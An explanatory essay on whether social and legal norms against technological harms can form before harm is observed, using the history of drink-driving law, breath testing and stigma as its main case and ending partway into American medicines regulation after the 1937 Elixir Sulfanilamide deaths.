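# Can social and legal norms against technological harms form before harms are observed?

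## What does it mean for a norm to form before the harm?

People restrain dangerous uses of technology through law and through informal disapproval that makes them shameful. Many of these restraints grew out of harm that people had already seen, counted and come to condemn. Drink-driving is the standard example. In the United States, 11,904 people died in 2024 in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 per cent, according to *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. The yearly counts from 2015 to 2024 add up to about 116,000 deaths. The agency counts crashes that involved such a driver and does not claim that alcohol caused each one. Britain's official series, in *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026), goes back to 1979.

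Some technologies may never allow a record like this. An engineered virus or a very capable AI system might do so much damage in its first serious accident that nobody could collect a decade of statistics. Baronchelli (2023) raises a further worry in *Shaping New Norms for AI*, arguing that AI changes much faster than norms usually form. Whether norms against technological harms can form before anyone has observed the harm depends partly on what counts as a norm and, more than one might expect, on what counts as "before".

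### Social norms and legal norms

A legal norm is a rule set by law, whether or not people think breaking it is wrong. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not.

That wording for social norms condenses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition in *The Grammar of Society* (2006, chapter 1). She keeps the term for informal rules, whose penalties, if any, range from gossip to ostracism. Her definition applies to situations where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from some restraint. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know about it and would prefer to obey it provided they believe that enough others obey it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to obey it (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation must include the prospect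 of punishment or reward, while others need only feel that the expectation is legitimate.

A guest leaves a party after four glasses of wine. She would like to drive home but calls a taxi. If she does this because hardly anyone she knows drives after drinking and her friends would think badly of her for driving, she is following a social norm. If she calls the taxi only because she is afraid of crashing, she isn't, since she would do the same whatever her friends did or thought.

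Because the preference to obey is conditional, a norm can exist while nobody follows it. Many people may be willing to obey if they think others are obeying, but doubt that others are.

Law and social norms can also differ. Bicchieri describes a culture where bribing officials is illegal and many individuals privately condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Drink-driving was once similarly tolerated in Britain. It had been illegal to be drunk in charge of a road vehicle since the first days of motoring, yet respectable people went on doing it for decades. *How the war on drunk driving was won* (Works in Progress, 2024) describes the author's grandfather, an Essex doctor married to a magistrate, who once watched judges and fellow doctors stagger out to their cars after a night at the opera. Social norms can also exist without laws, as when people learn not to stare at passing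 strangers or touch someone they barely know while talking, without any statute requiring it.

A parliament could ban a technology in advance without changing how the public feels about it, and a profession could come to regard an experiment as disgraceful even if no law prohibits it. Anyone who claims that a norm "formed early" therefore has to specify whether they mean a legal norm or a social one.

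Bicchieri's account is also hard to apply to a technology that hardly anyone has used. Her empirical expectations normally come from watching people conform over a long time, and here there has been no conduct to watch. Prohibitions make this harder because people obey them by not acting. An observer can't tell whether people are refraining because of a norm or because they lack the means or the wish to act. The only way to find out is to ask them what they believe and expect.

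Still, a norm can exist without visible obedience. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. A visitor would have seen very little reciprocity among the Ik, even though the norm of reciprocity was the reason they worked at night.

### A harm and a type of harm

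In one sense, drink-driving law already acts before the harm, since most of the drivers convicted in England and Wales in 2024 had hurt nobody. Courts there convicted 27,221 people that year whose main offence was driving, or attempting to drive, over the alcohol limit. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* gives 4,360 police-recorded injury collisions involving a driver over the limit in the same year, across the whole of Great Britain. Even if every one of those collisions had led to a conviction, more than four in five of the convicted drivers would not have been involved in any of them. The true share is probably a little lower, because some injuries never reach the police.

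They had committed an endangerment offence, a crime that consists in creating a risk, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Duff's *Criminalizing Endangerment* contrasts endangering people with attacking them. An attacker intends harm, so an attack that causes none has failed. Someone who merely endangers others, such as a drunk driver, creates a significant risk of harm without aiming at it, so they have not failed if nothing happens and may be relieved.

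Legal systems differ in how they reach such people. The Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, contains a general offence of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. English law has no equivalent and instead criminalises particular dangerous acts. A general offence might cover a danger from new technology as soon as it arises, whereas lawmakers have to notice a danger before they can write a specific offence for it. Even under a general offence, a court would still need some reason to think the risk significant.

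*‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) examines how much danger a driver must create to be guilty, with drink-driving as its main case. British law has two separate offences. Section 4 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 covers driving while unfit through drink or drugs, and the prosecution must show that the driver was unfit. Section 5 covers driving with more than a prescribed amount of alcohol in the body. In England and Wales the limit is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, the same as the American 0.08 per cent. This is a per se limit, meaning that driving above it is an offence even if the prosecution doesn't prove impairment.

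Duff and Marshall describe a driver going round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If a car is coming the other way, the driver has endangered the person in it, even if the cars don't collide. If the road is empty, the driver has endangered no one but has still taken a chance with other people's safety, which is also dangerous driving. German law grades drink-driving offences similarly. Driving while unfit through drink carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it endangers a particular person or valuable property.

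Many people who drive over the limit without incident resemble the driver on the empty road, because they take a chance without knowing whether the drink has impaired them. But some may know, perhaps from tests, that they drive as safely as ever when slightly over the limit. Such a driver neither creates an unreasonable risk nor takes a chance on creating one, but she still commits an offence under Section 5. Lawyers often classify the offence as "abstract endangerment". Duff and Marshall find that label unhelpful because this driver doesn't endanger anyone, even abstractly.

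They resolve this by separating two principles that people tend to treat as one under the name "the harm principle". Under the first, there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if it wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. This principle supports section 4, but it does not support criminalising a driver who knows she is safe. Under the second, there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm. A fixed limit that covers some harmless driving can therefore be legitimate if it prevents enough dangerous driving.

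This second principle needs strong evidence because nothing about the safe driver herself supports convicting her. The case for the rule rests entirely on facts about drivers in general, such as how often people at that level crash, how well they judge their own fitness, and whether a fixed limit keeps them from driving. Laboratory tests of reaction times could supply some of those facts without anyone getting hurt, but many came from crashes. The law can act confidently before an individual harm because the type of harm is already familiar. Without that familiarity, a similar rule would be much harder to defend, especially to the people it stops from doing something they believe is safe.

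### Ex ante and ex post rules

Economists and lawyers have their own vocabulary for the timing of rules. An ex ante rule applies before the harm: licences, bans and safety standards are the usual kinds. An ex post rule applies after it, and makes the person responsible pay compensation or undergo punishment. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, point out that governments often use both on the same activity. An American drug company must test a medicine before the Food and Drug Administration will license it, and patients whom the medicine injures can still sue afterwards. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, divides the timeline more finely. The state can step in before a dangerous act, as when it refuses a nuclear plant permission to operate. It can step in after the act but without waiting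 for harm, as when it fines a hotel that has no sprinklers, fire or no fire. Or it can wait for the harm. Drink-driving law mostly works like the sprinkler fine. The driver has already driven, but the penalty doesn't depend on a crash, so measured from the harm the rule is ex ante. (Which timing works better is a separate matter, and depends among other things on whether the state or the private party knows more about the danger.)

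"Ex ante" and "anticipatory" mean different things, though they are easily confused. "Ex ante" describes when a rule takes effect, not when people learned of the danger. The drink-driving limit is an ex ante rule, but it rests on long experience of harm. A legislature could also pass an ex post rule with no knowledge of the danger, such as a statute that makes the owners of an untried machine liable for any damage it causes.

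### Three meanings of "before"

An anticipatory norm is a social or legal norm that forms before the technology it covers has caused the harm the norm is meant to prevent. The modern drink-driving limit is clearly not one, but many other rules are harder to classify because people can mean different things by acting "before the harm".

They may mean *unprecedented harm*, a kind of harm that nobody has seen from any source. Genetic engineering as it looked in the 1980s comes close. Kolstad and colleagues used it as an example of a technology whose possible accidents science might understand poorly, both in their likelihood and in their size. They contrasted it with car accidents, where the costs and benefits of precaution were well known. Someone who wants a rule against unprecedented harm can support it with theory and argument, but has no past cases to cite.

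A norm can also form before the harm in the sense that the technology itself has not yet caused harm but a similar one has, which we can call *analogous harm*. Works in Progress notes that the British offence of being drunk in charge of a vehicle existed from the start of motoring. People did not need to see drunk motorists cause casualties first, because they had long known that driving a horse and cart while drunk was dangerous.

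The technology may also have already done some of the harm, but only in small amounts (*small-scale harm*). In an example adapted from Duff and Marshall, a few households that tip their waste into a river may cause a bad smell and perhaps an upset stomach downstream, but if a whole town does it, people's health is in real danger. A rule made while only the few households are tipping can be based on observed harm, but the observations can mislead. Some harms hardly appear below a threshold, so the small case looks like proof of safety.

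The boundaries between these categories depend on how broadly one describes the harm. A laboratory-made plague has a precedent if it is described simply as "disease", while the first crash of each new model of car is unprecedented if it is described in enough detail. A workable test is whether the harm would come about in the same way as one already on record. Drunk drivers of carriages and cars both cause harm through slow reactions and poor judgement while controlling something heavy, so drunk driving in a car counts as an analogous harm. An accident that would happen in a way nobody has yet observed counts as unprecedented, even if the resulting deaths would look familiar.

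The later cases, from nineteenth-century weapons bans to the AI laws of 2025 and 2026, fall into these three groups, though a few may belong in more than one. The distinction matters because success in one group is poor evidence about another. For example, lawmakers' ability to extend a rule from carts to cars is weak evidence that they could have written the rule without any experience of carts.

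## How did drink-driving become illegal and then shameful?

Section 12 of Britain's *Licensing Act 1872* made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a carriage, horse, cattle or steam engine on a highway or in another public place. The penalty was a fine of up to forty shillings or up to a month in prison, with hard labour at the court's discretion. The same provision covered people carrying loaded firearms while drunk. Practical cars were still more than a decade away, but the word "carriage" could cover a motor cab. On 10 September 1897, a 25-year-old London taxi driver named George Smith drove his cab into a building. According to *First drunk driving arrest* (History.com, 2009), he was the first person in the world to be arrested for drunk driving. He pleaded guilty and was fined 25 shillings.

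America also had a precedent in the ban on railway workers drinking on duty, which dated from 1843. In 1904 the *Quarterly Journal of Inebriation* printed an editorial about 25 fatal crashes of "automobile wagons". Nineteen of the drivers had drunk alcohol within an hour of the crash, and the journal's correspondent thought that drinkers were more dangerous driving these wagons than driving locomotives. (This account comes from a 2005 report by Richard Blomberg and colleagues, quoted by Drug Policy Facts.) The count proves little on its own, because nobody knew how many of the drivers who got home safely had also been drinking. Nobody answered that question on a large scale for nearly sixty years.

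New Jersey outlawed drunk driving in 1906 and New York in 1910, though *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* (Voas and Fell, 2011) treats New York's law as the first. So the earliest bans came before there was any real record of casualties from cars, and were based on harm seen in analogous cases.

They also seem to have changed little. The offence was "driving while intoxicated" or something similar, and a police officer had to persuade the court that the driver's behaviour amounted to intoxication. In Britain most offenders got away with a warning or a light penalty, and well-off motorists could hire lawyers who knew how to exploit the contradictions in traffic law. Between the wars the Ministry of Transport and the Home Office blocked attempts at reform. The historian Bill Luckin describes the period up to the 1960s as one of legislative paralysis, which he attributes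 in *Anti-drink driving reform in Britain, c. 1920-1980* to the conservatism of governments, members of Parliament and the public.

### From drunkenness to a number

The vague offence left too much room for argument about who was drunk. Chemistry removed most of it. In 1918 the Swedish scientist Erik Widmark published a way to measure alcohol in a few drops of blood from a finger or earlobe, and in 1924 he and a colleague, Tandberg, added a formula for estimating it without a sample, which *Review of Ethanol Intoxication Sensing Technologies and Techniques* sets out. In simplified form it is:

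C = A / (r × W) − β × T

C is the concentration of alcohol in the blood, A is the amount of alcohol drunk, W is the person's weight, r is a factor for how alcohol spreads through the body's water, β is the rate at which the body clears alcohol, and T is the time since drinking began.

Suppose an 80-kilogram man drinks 60 grams of alcohol, a little over three pints of ordinary beer. If r is 0.7, the first term is about 107 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. If his body clears 15 milligrams an hour, two hours after his first sip he is at about 77, just under the limit that Britain later adopted. The estimate is rough, because r and β vary from person to person and r differs between men and women. But the formula links the number of drinks to the concentration of alcohol in the blood, which made it possible to think of drunkenness as a quantity.

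Breath was easier to collect than blood. Rolla Harger, an American professor of biochemistry, patented the balloon-like Drunkometer in 1936, and Robert Borkenstein, who had served in the Indiana state police, followed with the Breathalyzer in 1953. Such machines rely on a fixed ratio of about 2,100 to 1 between the alcohol in a given volume of blood and the alcohol in the same volume of breath. Voas and Fell note that the Breathalyzer let ordinary police officers at a local station carry out tests good enough for court.

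Legislators could now write a blood alcohol limit into law, and some did so very early. Norway made it an offence in 1936 to drive above a set blood alcohol concentration, and Sweden followed in 1941. Indiana adopted a limit of 150 milligrams in 1939, but exceeding it only created a presumption that the driver was impaired. Nebraska was the first American state to make driving above 150 milligrams an offence in itself, according to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*.

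These early limits do not fit easily with the view that the prohibition grew out of observed harm. *Deterrence of Drinking and Driving in France* (Ross, McCleary and Epperlein, 1981) points out that the Scandinavian laws did not at first rest on detailed scientific information, and that research justified them only later. Norway's legislators had decades of experience with motoring, but they had no data showing how crash risk rose with blood alcohol when they set a limit and made prison the penalty for exceeding it, even for a first offence.

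### The Grand Rapids study

Borkenstein, by then a professor at Indiana University, led the study that finally compared drivers who crashed with drivers who did not. His team worked from July 1962 to June 1963 in Grand Rapids, Michigan, a city of about 200,000 people with a cooperative police force. *Alcohol and Road Accidents* (Allsop, 1966) summarised and partly reanalysed the results for the British government's Road Research Laboratory.

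The accident group was meant to include every driver in an accident that year, apart from those in slight accidents that people reported late. Of these 9,353 drivers, the researchers failed to interview 2,764, or nearly 30 per cent, mostly because they or the police couldn't get to the scene. If drunk drivers were more likely than others to be missed, the study understated the danger. The missing drivers did not differ significantly from the rest in age or sex, which is somewhat reassuring.

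Choosing the control group was harder. Accidents and drinking are both more common in certain places and at certain hours, so a random sample of the city's drivers would not have been a fair comparison. The team instead drew 2,000 accidents at random from the records of 27,000 in the previous three years. For each one, an interviewer went to the block where it had happened, at the same hour, on the same day of the week and as near as possible to the same date. A police officer there stopped four vehicles at random. This gave about 8,000 control drivers, who had been exposed to roughly the same roads, traffic and darkness as the drivers who crashed. More than 97 per cent cooperated, giving a breath sample by blowing through a drinking straw into a plastic bag.

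To compare the groups, the researchers worked out how many accident drivers they would expect in each band of blood alcohol if alcohol made no difference. If a band contains a accident drivers and c controls, and the full groups number A and C, the expected number is

e = A × (a + c) / (A + C)

and the "accident involvement index" is the percentage by which a exceeds e. The index is deliberately cautious. With groups of equal size it can't go above 100, however dangerous the band is.

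Drivers with less than 40 milligrams of alcohol in their blood appeared in the accident group less often than expected. Drivers with 40 milligrams or more appeared more often than expected, and the excess grew rapidly at higher levels. When the researchers compared each band with drivers who had almost no alcohol in their blood, the difference became statistically significant at 80 milligrams.

The first of these results probably doesn't mean that a small drink makes people safer. In the same study, people who reported drinking often had fewer accidents than those who reported drinking rarely or never. Someone with 20 milligrams of alcohol in the blood on an ordinary afternoon is quite likely to be a frequent drinker, so comparing such people with sober drivers partly compares frequent drinkers with everyone else. Allsop thought that risk probably rose steadily even between 10 and 49 milligrams,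 although the statistical support for this was weak.

The 80-milligram figure also depends on how many drivers the study tested. A larger study might have found a statistically significant difference at a lower level. Allsop also calculated that, ignoring any risk below 80 milligrams, removing the effect of alcohol would have cut the number of drivers in accidents by 6 per cent. That is a minimum estimate for accidents of all kinds. Alcohol plays a much larger part in fatal crashes. Ross and colleagues cite research from many countries that found it in close to half of them.

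Still, the risk had now been measured on this scale for the first time, and governments could use the results. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, a European review, credits US evidence from this period with making the link between drink-driving and road deaths irrefutable. Britain adopted a limit of 80 milligrams the year after Allsop's report, and the two are probably connected.

### Did the new laws work?

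Barbara Castle, the transport minister, brought in the limit with the Road Safety Act 1967, and roadside breath tests began that October. Motorists and businesses attacked the tests as an infringement of public freedom, as Mensa's *The dawn of the breathalyser* (2024) recounts. The police could test a driver only if they had a reason, such as a crash, a serious traffic offence or a suspicion that the driver had been drinking.

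Casualties fell, but they can fall for many reasons. To isolate the Act's effect, Ross (1973), in *Law, science, and accidents*, compared weekend nights, when many people drink and drive, with commuting hours, when few do. Better roads or safer cars should reduce casualties at both times, whereas a law against drink-driving should reduce them mostly on weekend nights. He concluded that the Act had reduced casualties.

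A decade later Phillips, Ray and Votey (1984), in *Forecasting Highway Casualties*, tested the same law differently, using a model that related monthly casualties to traffic, rainfall, alcohol consumption and the Act itself. They confirmed that the Act had significantly reduced casualties. But it accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variation, against 48.8 per cent for miles driven and rainfall together. Traffic and weather are bound to account for more of the monthly variation, because they change every month and a law comes into force only once. The 2.7 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many lives the Act saved, but it does mean that someone looking at the raw monthly figures could easily have missed the effect, or imagined one.

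France offers a closer look at how such a law can wear off. It already had a limit of 80 milligrams from 1970, and in July 1978 it went further than Britain by letting police test every driver who passed through a roadblock, with no need for suspicion. Almost everyone heard about it. In a survey that August, 97 per cent of adults knew of the law, and by the following January people favoured its provisions by nearly four to one. Ross and colleagues measured what happened next:

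| Monthly series | Change at the start | Time until 95 per cent of the effect had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in crashes, all France | −12.5 per cent | 8.4 months |
| Deaths in crashes, all France | −13.9 per cent | 12.9 months |
| Injury crashes, weekend nights, mainly rural areas | −34.9 per cent | 9.6 months |
| Deaths, weekend nights, mainly rural areas | −35.2 per cent | 8.2 months |

Midweek daytime deaths, the control, did not change significantly, so the law probably caused the drop on weekend nights. Ross and colleagues estimated that it prevented about 700 deaths and 11,000 injuries. Casualties then returned to their earlier course, as they had after similar laws elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that the publicity made people overestimate their chance of getting caught, until they learned otherwise from experience. A legal norm that almost everybody knew and most people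 approved of was evidently not enough to create a lasting social norm, at least not within a year or two.

The evidence for Scotland is thinner. It lowered its limit from 80 to 50 milligrams in December 2014, and over the next nine months the police recorded 12.5 per cent fewer offences than a year earlier, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *A brief history of drink-driving policy*. Offences fell even though drivers between 50 and 80 milligrams were now breaking the law. This is modest support for the change at best, because recorded offences depend on how many drivers the police test, the French effect vanished over about the same period, and the figure doesn't show whether the change prevented any crashes. The British government has since announced that it intends to cut the limit to 50 milligrams elsewhere, and to 20 for new drivers, according to Autocar's *The outrageous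 history of the UK’s battle with drunk drivers*.

For much of the 1990s, Americans argued over a smaller step, lowering the legal limit from 100 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to 80. In 1999 a review by Congress's auditors found no conclusive evidence that the lower limit saved lives by itself. A later review of nine studies found a median fall of 7 per cent in deaths in states that had adopted it, and estimated that 400 to 600 fewer people would die each year if every state did so. In 2000 Congress passed a law that cut highway money for states that refused, and by 2004 every state had adopted the limit. CDC (2014), the American public health agency, presents the episode as a success for evidence-based policy, which seems fair. It is also an example of how much evidence a legislature may ask for before tightening an existing rule.

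### How the stigma grew

Broughton (1990), in *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data*, looked at a longer period and estimated that casualties in British drink-drive accidents fell by about half between 1979 and 1988. He couldn't count them directly because police tested only between a tenth and a fifth of the drivers in accidents, so he compared casualties in the drinking hours, 10 pm to 4 am, with those during the rest of the day. On roads in towns, deaths in the drinking hours fell from 38 per cent of the number for the rest of the day in 1979 to 25 per cent by the end of 1988.

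The ratio dropped sharply in 1983, when a new law introduced breath tests that courts would accept as evidence. But it was already falling before the law, and it kept falling long afterwards. Broughton concluded that something other than the law must have contributed, and suggested the cumulative effect of publicity campaigns. He also warned that people's evening travel habits and better street lighting could have played a part. One would expect a slow decline like this if attitudes were changing. France, by contrast, had a sudden drop followed by a recovery.

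Works in Progress describes a loop through which a law that works by fear might produce a norm that works by shame. When police catch more offenders, some people stop driving after drinking. As drink-driving becomes less common, people judge it more harshly because it is unusual. That disapproval deters others who had little fear of the police but care what their friends think, so drink-driving becomes rarer still. In Bicchieri's terms, enforcement first changes what people expect others to do, and then what they believe others expect of them. The loop depends on most drunk drivers being "conditional offenders", people who break a rule only if doing so seems normal.

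The loop also helps explain why penalties grew in stages. Jurors who drive home from the pub after drinking are reluctant to send a man to prison for it. A fine or a temporary driving ban is easier to accept, especially when the driver has hurt nobody. Once most people had stopped drink-driving, the remaining offenders got less sympathy, and Parliament could go further. The maximum sentence in Britain for causing death by dangerous driving rose from five years in 1988 to ten in 1993 and life in 2022.

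Victims and their families helped change both laws and attitudes. The best-known norm entrepreneur in this field (a person, group or state that campaigns for a new norm) is Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which led a wave of citizen activism in the United States from 1980. MADD set up offices and chapters in most states and lobbied for particular laws. Voas and Fell report that as the movement grew, media coverage of drink-driving increased substantially and the number of bills on the subject in state legislatures rose fivefold. In France, a single bereaved father may have prompted the 1978 law. The president of the National Assembly's law commission traced it to an official in Maine-et-Loire whose son had reportedly died when a drunk driver hit him and fled. By this account, the father campaigned for a tougher law and persuaded a deputy to propose one.

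He met resistance, even though France had over 15,000 road deaths a year. French police statistics suggested that alcohol was seldom a factor in crashes. Foreign studies had found otherwise, but opponents could reply that they weren't about France, and Ross and colleagues call the lack of French data a major political handicap. Claude Got, a doctor at a hospital outside Paris, went back through the reports on drivers judged responsible for fatal crashes and estimated that about 40 per cent had been over the limit. Critics objected that his sample came from one region, so he repeated the work with national data and got similar results. This episode ought to make us careful with the phrase "observed harm", because thousands of people a year were visibly dying on the roads, but the harm from alcohol didn't count as observed for political purposes until somebody measured it.

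Publicity mattered as well, though it is hard to say how much. British officials point to a large fall in casualties in 1987, when campaigns moved from warning drivers that they would get caught to telling them that they endangered lives. The Institute of Alcohol Studies cautions that tougher laws and heavier enforcement arrived over the same years. The evidence from American police checkpoints is stronger. Officers may stop drivers but can't breath-test them without signs of drinking, and they miss about half of those over the limit. Yet a review of ten studies found that checkpoints reduced the crashes likely to involve alcohol by 20 per cent, about the same as in Australia, where the police test everyone they stop. Voas and Fell also cite a study in which strong news coverage doubled the effect of an enforcement programme. Both findings suggest that what drivers expect to happen matters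 more than how many people the police catch.

A campaign in Montana in 2002 and 2003 tried to reduce drink-driving by changing what young adults believed about their peers. Beforehand, over 40 per cent of young adults there said they always arranged a sober driver before going out to drink, but on average they thought only about 30 per cent of their peers did. Television, radio and posters in the west of the state carried messages such as "Most Montana young adults (4 out of 5) don't drink and drive", while the east got no campaign and served as the control. Afterwards, young adults in the west estimated that just under 40 per cent of their peers used sober drivers, but estimates in the east had hardly changed. Those in the west were also more likely to say they used sober drivers themselves, and alcohol-related deaths fell slightly but significantly compared with the east, according to Works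 in Progress.

The Montana campaign is about as clean a field test of Bicchieri's account as one could hope for, though it covers one sparsely populated state and relies heavily on self-reports. The campaign also needed a true and encouraging fact to advertise. Most young people in Montana already behaved well, so it only had to tell them that.

### How far can the causes be separated?

Drink-drive deaths in Britain fell from 1,450 in 1980 to 220 in 2020, according to Works in Progress. The Department for Transport (2017) reports a similar fall, from 1,640 in 1979 to 200 in 2015. In America, deaths fell from about 28,000 in 1980 to 11,654 in 2020, according to Works in Progress, although those two counts may not use the same definition. American deaths then rose to more than 13,500 in 2022, according to EBSCO's *Drunk driving as a criminal offense*, before falling to 11,904 in 2024, according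 to NHTSA.

Works in Progress argues that stigma was the main cause of the fall in drink-drive deaths. It notes that British road deaths in general fell much more slowly, from around 6,000 to 1,500. But those totals include drink-drive deaths. Excluding them, road deaths fell from about 4,550 to about 1,280, or 72 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for drink-drive deaths. If drink-drive deaths had fallen at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 410 in 2020 instead of 220. By this crude calculation, most of the fall since 1980 came from things that made all driving safer, such as better cars, seat belts and emergency medicine, and the change in drinking habits roughly halved the deaths that remained.

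This comparison probably understates the change in behaviour. It starts in 1980, thirteen years after the breathalyser arrived, and some of the fall in other deaths must also have come from changes in how people drive. But it is still a reason not to credit the whole decline to a norm.

For the United States there is a more careful estimate. An analysis by Jennifer Dang, which Voas and Fell report, used data on fatal crashes from 1982 to 2005 and attributed 44 per cent of the reduction to five kinds of state law:

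- a per se limit of 100 milligrams
- a lower limit of 80 milligrams
- immediate suspension of the licence of a driver arrested over the limit
- a minimum drinking age of 21
- a ban on any alcohol in the blood of drivers under 21

Dang attributed much of the rest to an ageing population and a growing share of women among drivers, since older people and women have fewer alcohol-related fatal crashes. She attributed a little more to a small drop in drinking. States adopted the five laws at different times, so she could compare states that had a law with states that didn't have it yet.

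The analysis can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the stigma. MADD campaigned for these laws, newspapers covered the campaigns, and states where voters had become angry about drunk driving presumably legislated sooner. Some of the 44 per cent may therefore be due to public opinion. The laws may also have changed opinion, and so contributed to whatever the norm achieved later.

The effect of punishment on individual drivers is easier to isolate. A study of Washington State by the economist Benjamin Hansen compared drivers who tested just above the limit with drivers who tested just below it. The two groups were practically identical, except that only the first was punished. About 10 per cent of the punished drivers later got caught again, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Works in Progress takes effects of this size as a sign that deterrence alone can't explain the long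 decline, and attributes the rest to social norms. The first claim is convincing, but the second is weaker because it credits norms with everything deterrence doesn't explain, when safer cars also contributed.

The norm against drink-driving may now largely sustain itself. The Institute of Alcohol Studies found from police records that police in England carried out 25 per cent fewer breath tests in 2015 than in 2011. British drink-drive deaths stayed roughly level over those years, when they should arguably have risen if only fear of the police kept people from driving drunk. But deaths had also stopped falling, and a survey for the RAC, a motoring organisation, suggested that around five million drivers might have driven over the limit at least once in the previous year.

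### What did observed harm supply?

The bare prohibition, carried over from horses and steam engines, lay mostly idle for half a century or more. Observed harm did its work later, when it helped turn a vague offence into one that police could enforce and the public took seriously. It supplied five things, some of them less completely than the usual story suggests:

1. A measured risk. It took thousands of real crashes, and thousands of uneventful journeys to compare them with, to show how much alcohol matters on the road.

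2. A threshold. Legislators can choose one without crash data, as Norway's did. The American states that started at 150 milligrams, though, were nearly twice as high as where they ended up, and they came down as the evidence on fatal crashes accumulated.

3. Identifiable victims. A percentage has no relatives. The dead had parents who formed organisations, found legislators and kept going for years, and opponents who talked of liberty or the wine trade had to answer them.

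4. A way to detect offenders. Harm contributed least here, because Widmark's chemistry and the breath machines would have worked just as well if nobody had ever crashed. What the deaths provided was a reason for the public to put up with the tests.

5. Feedback on whether the rule worked. Researchers could see the French law fade within months, and American states could learn from one another's limits, because people went on dying in numbers large enough to analyse. When a ban is meant to prevent something that has never happened, the count is zero before the ban and, with luck, zero after it, and nobody can tell from the count whether the ban made any difference.

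## Do rules on dangerous technology usually wait for a disaster?

Some rules on dangerous technology follow a disaster, but many disasters have led to no new rule, and some technologies were regulated before they had hurt anyone. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of American medicines law, describes it as a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this "tragedy narrative", a shocking event angers the public and politicians respond with a law. Some famous laws came about this way, including the one that still governs American medicines. Drink-driving, by contrast, killed people a few at a time, and no single crash forced a government to act.

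### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that statistics about a problem often fail to get a government's attention, and that it may take a crisis, which he called a focusing event, to get it. Thomas Birkland later tightened Kingdon's loose definition so that researchers could study these events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes Birkland's criteria. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm is concentrated in one area or group of people, and the public and policymakers learn about the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will have any political effect.

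Drink-driving deaths don't qualify, since they were common and scattered. Politicians heard about them mostly through statistics documenting the problem, which Kingdon called indicators, and from campaigners who had lost someone.

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The clearest case of a disaster leading to new law was the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, when a tanker struck a reef in Alaska and released about ten million gallons of crude oil. Oil spill legislation had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years, and public outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers, according to *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that shaped technology policy, compiled by the research group AI Impacts.

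The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. AI Impacts describes the harm as too small to measure, and people had already taken sides over nuclear power. Safety rules were getting stricter before the accident, which reinforced the trend.

In the later book *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland names several conditions for turning awareness into policy: media attention, an issue that matters to a large part of the public, groups that already campaign on it, and policy ideas that are already worked out. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, also found that after a disaster some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it.

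Even a severe event may change little. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which one-off events rarely opened an opportunity for reform, which came instead as experience of the same problem built up. They also warn against treating a new law as proof that a government has learned something, because many such laws just put more money into existing programmes. Their own example is COVID-19. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and the third quarter of 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. These laws paid for relief, testing and care, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. (That was in the first months of an emergency, when relief was bound to come first.)

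The broadest test had a similar result. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) found that, across 85 countries over eight years, those that suffered more disasters, or worse ones, were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. The study covers natural hazards, not technologies, and eight years may be too short to catch slow reforms. Still, it tracks what happened after disasters, whereas people who tell the tragedy narrative start with existing laws and look back for a disaster.

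### From one medicine to all of them

American medicines law is the strongest evidence for the view that rules wait for a disaster. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with food. It required medicine labels to be honest and to disclose certain ingredients, such as morphine, but nobody had to test a medicine for safety before selling it.

By the 1930s, it was well known that products allowed under the 1906 Food and Drugs Act were harming people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assembled an exhibition of them, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that killed people slowly. Another drug, dinitrophenol, had caused many deaths and cases of blindness. Even so, a bill to replace the 1906 Act spent five years in Congress, according to *Part II* of the agency's own history.

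In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and remarkably effective drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that the company then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". In September and October the elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

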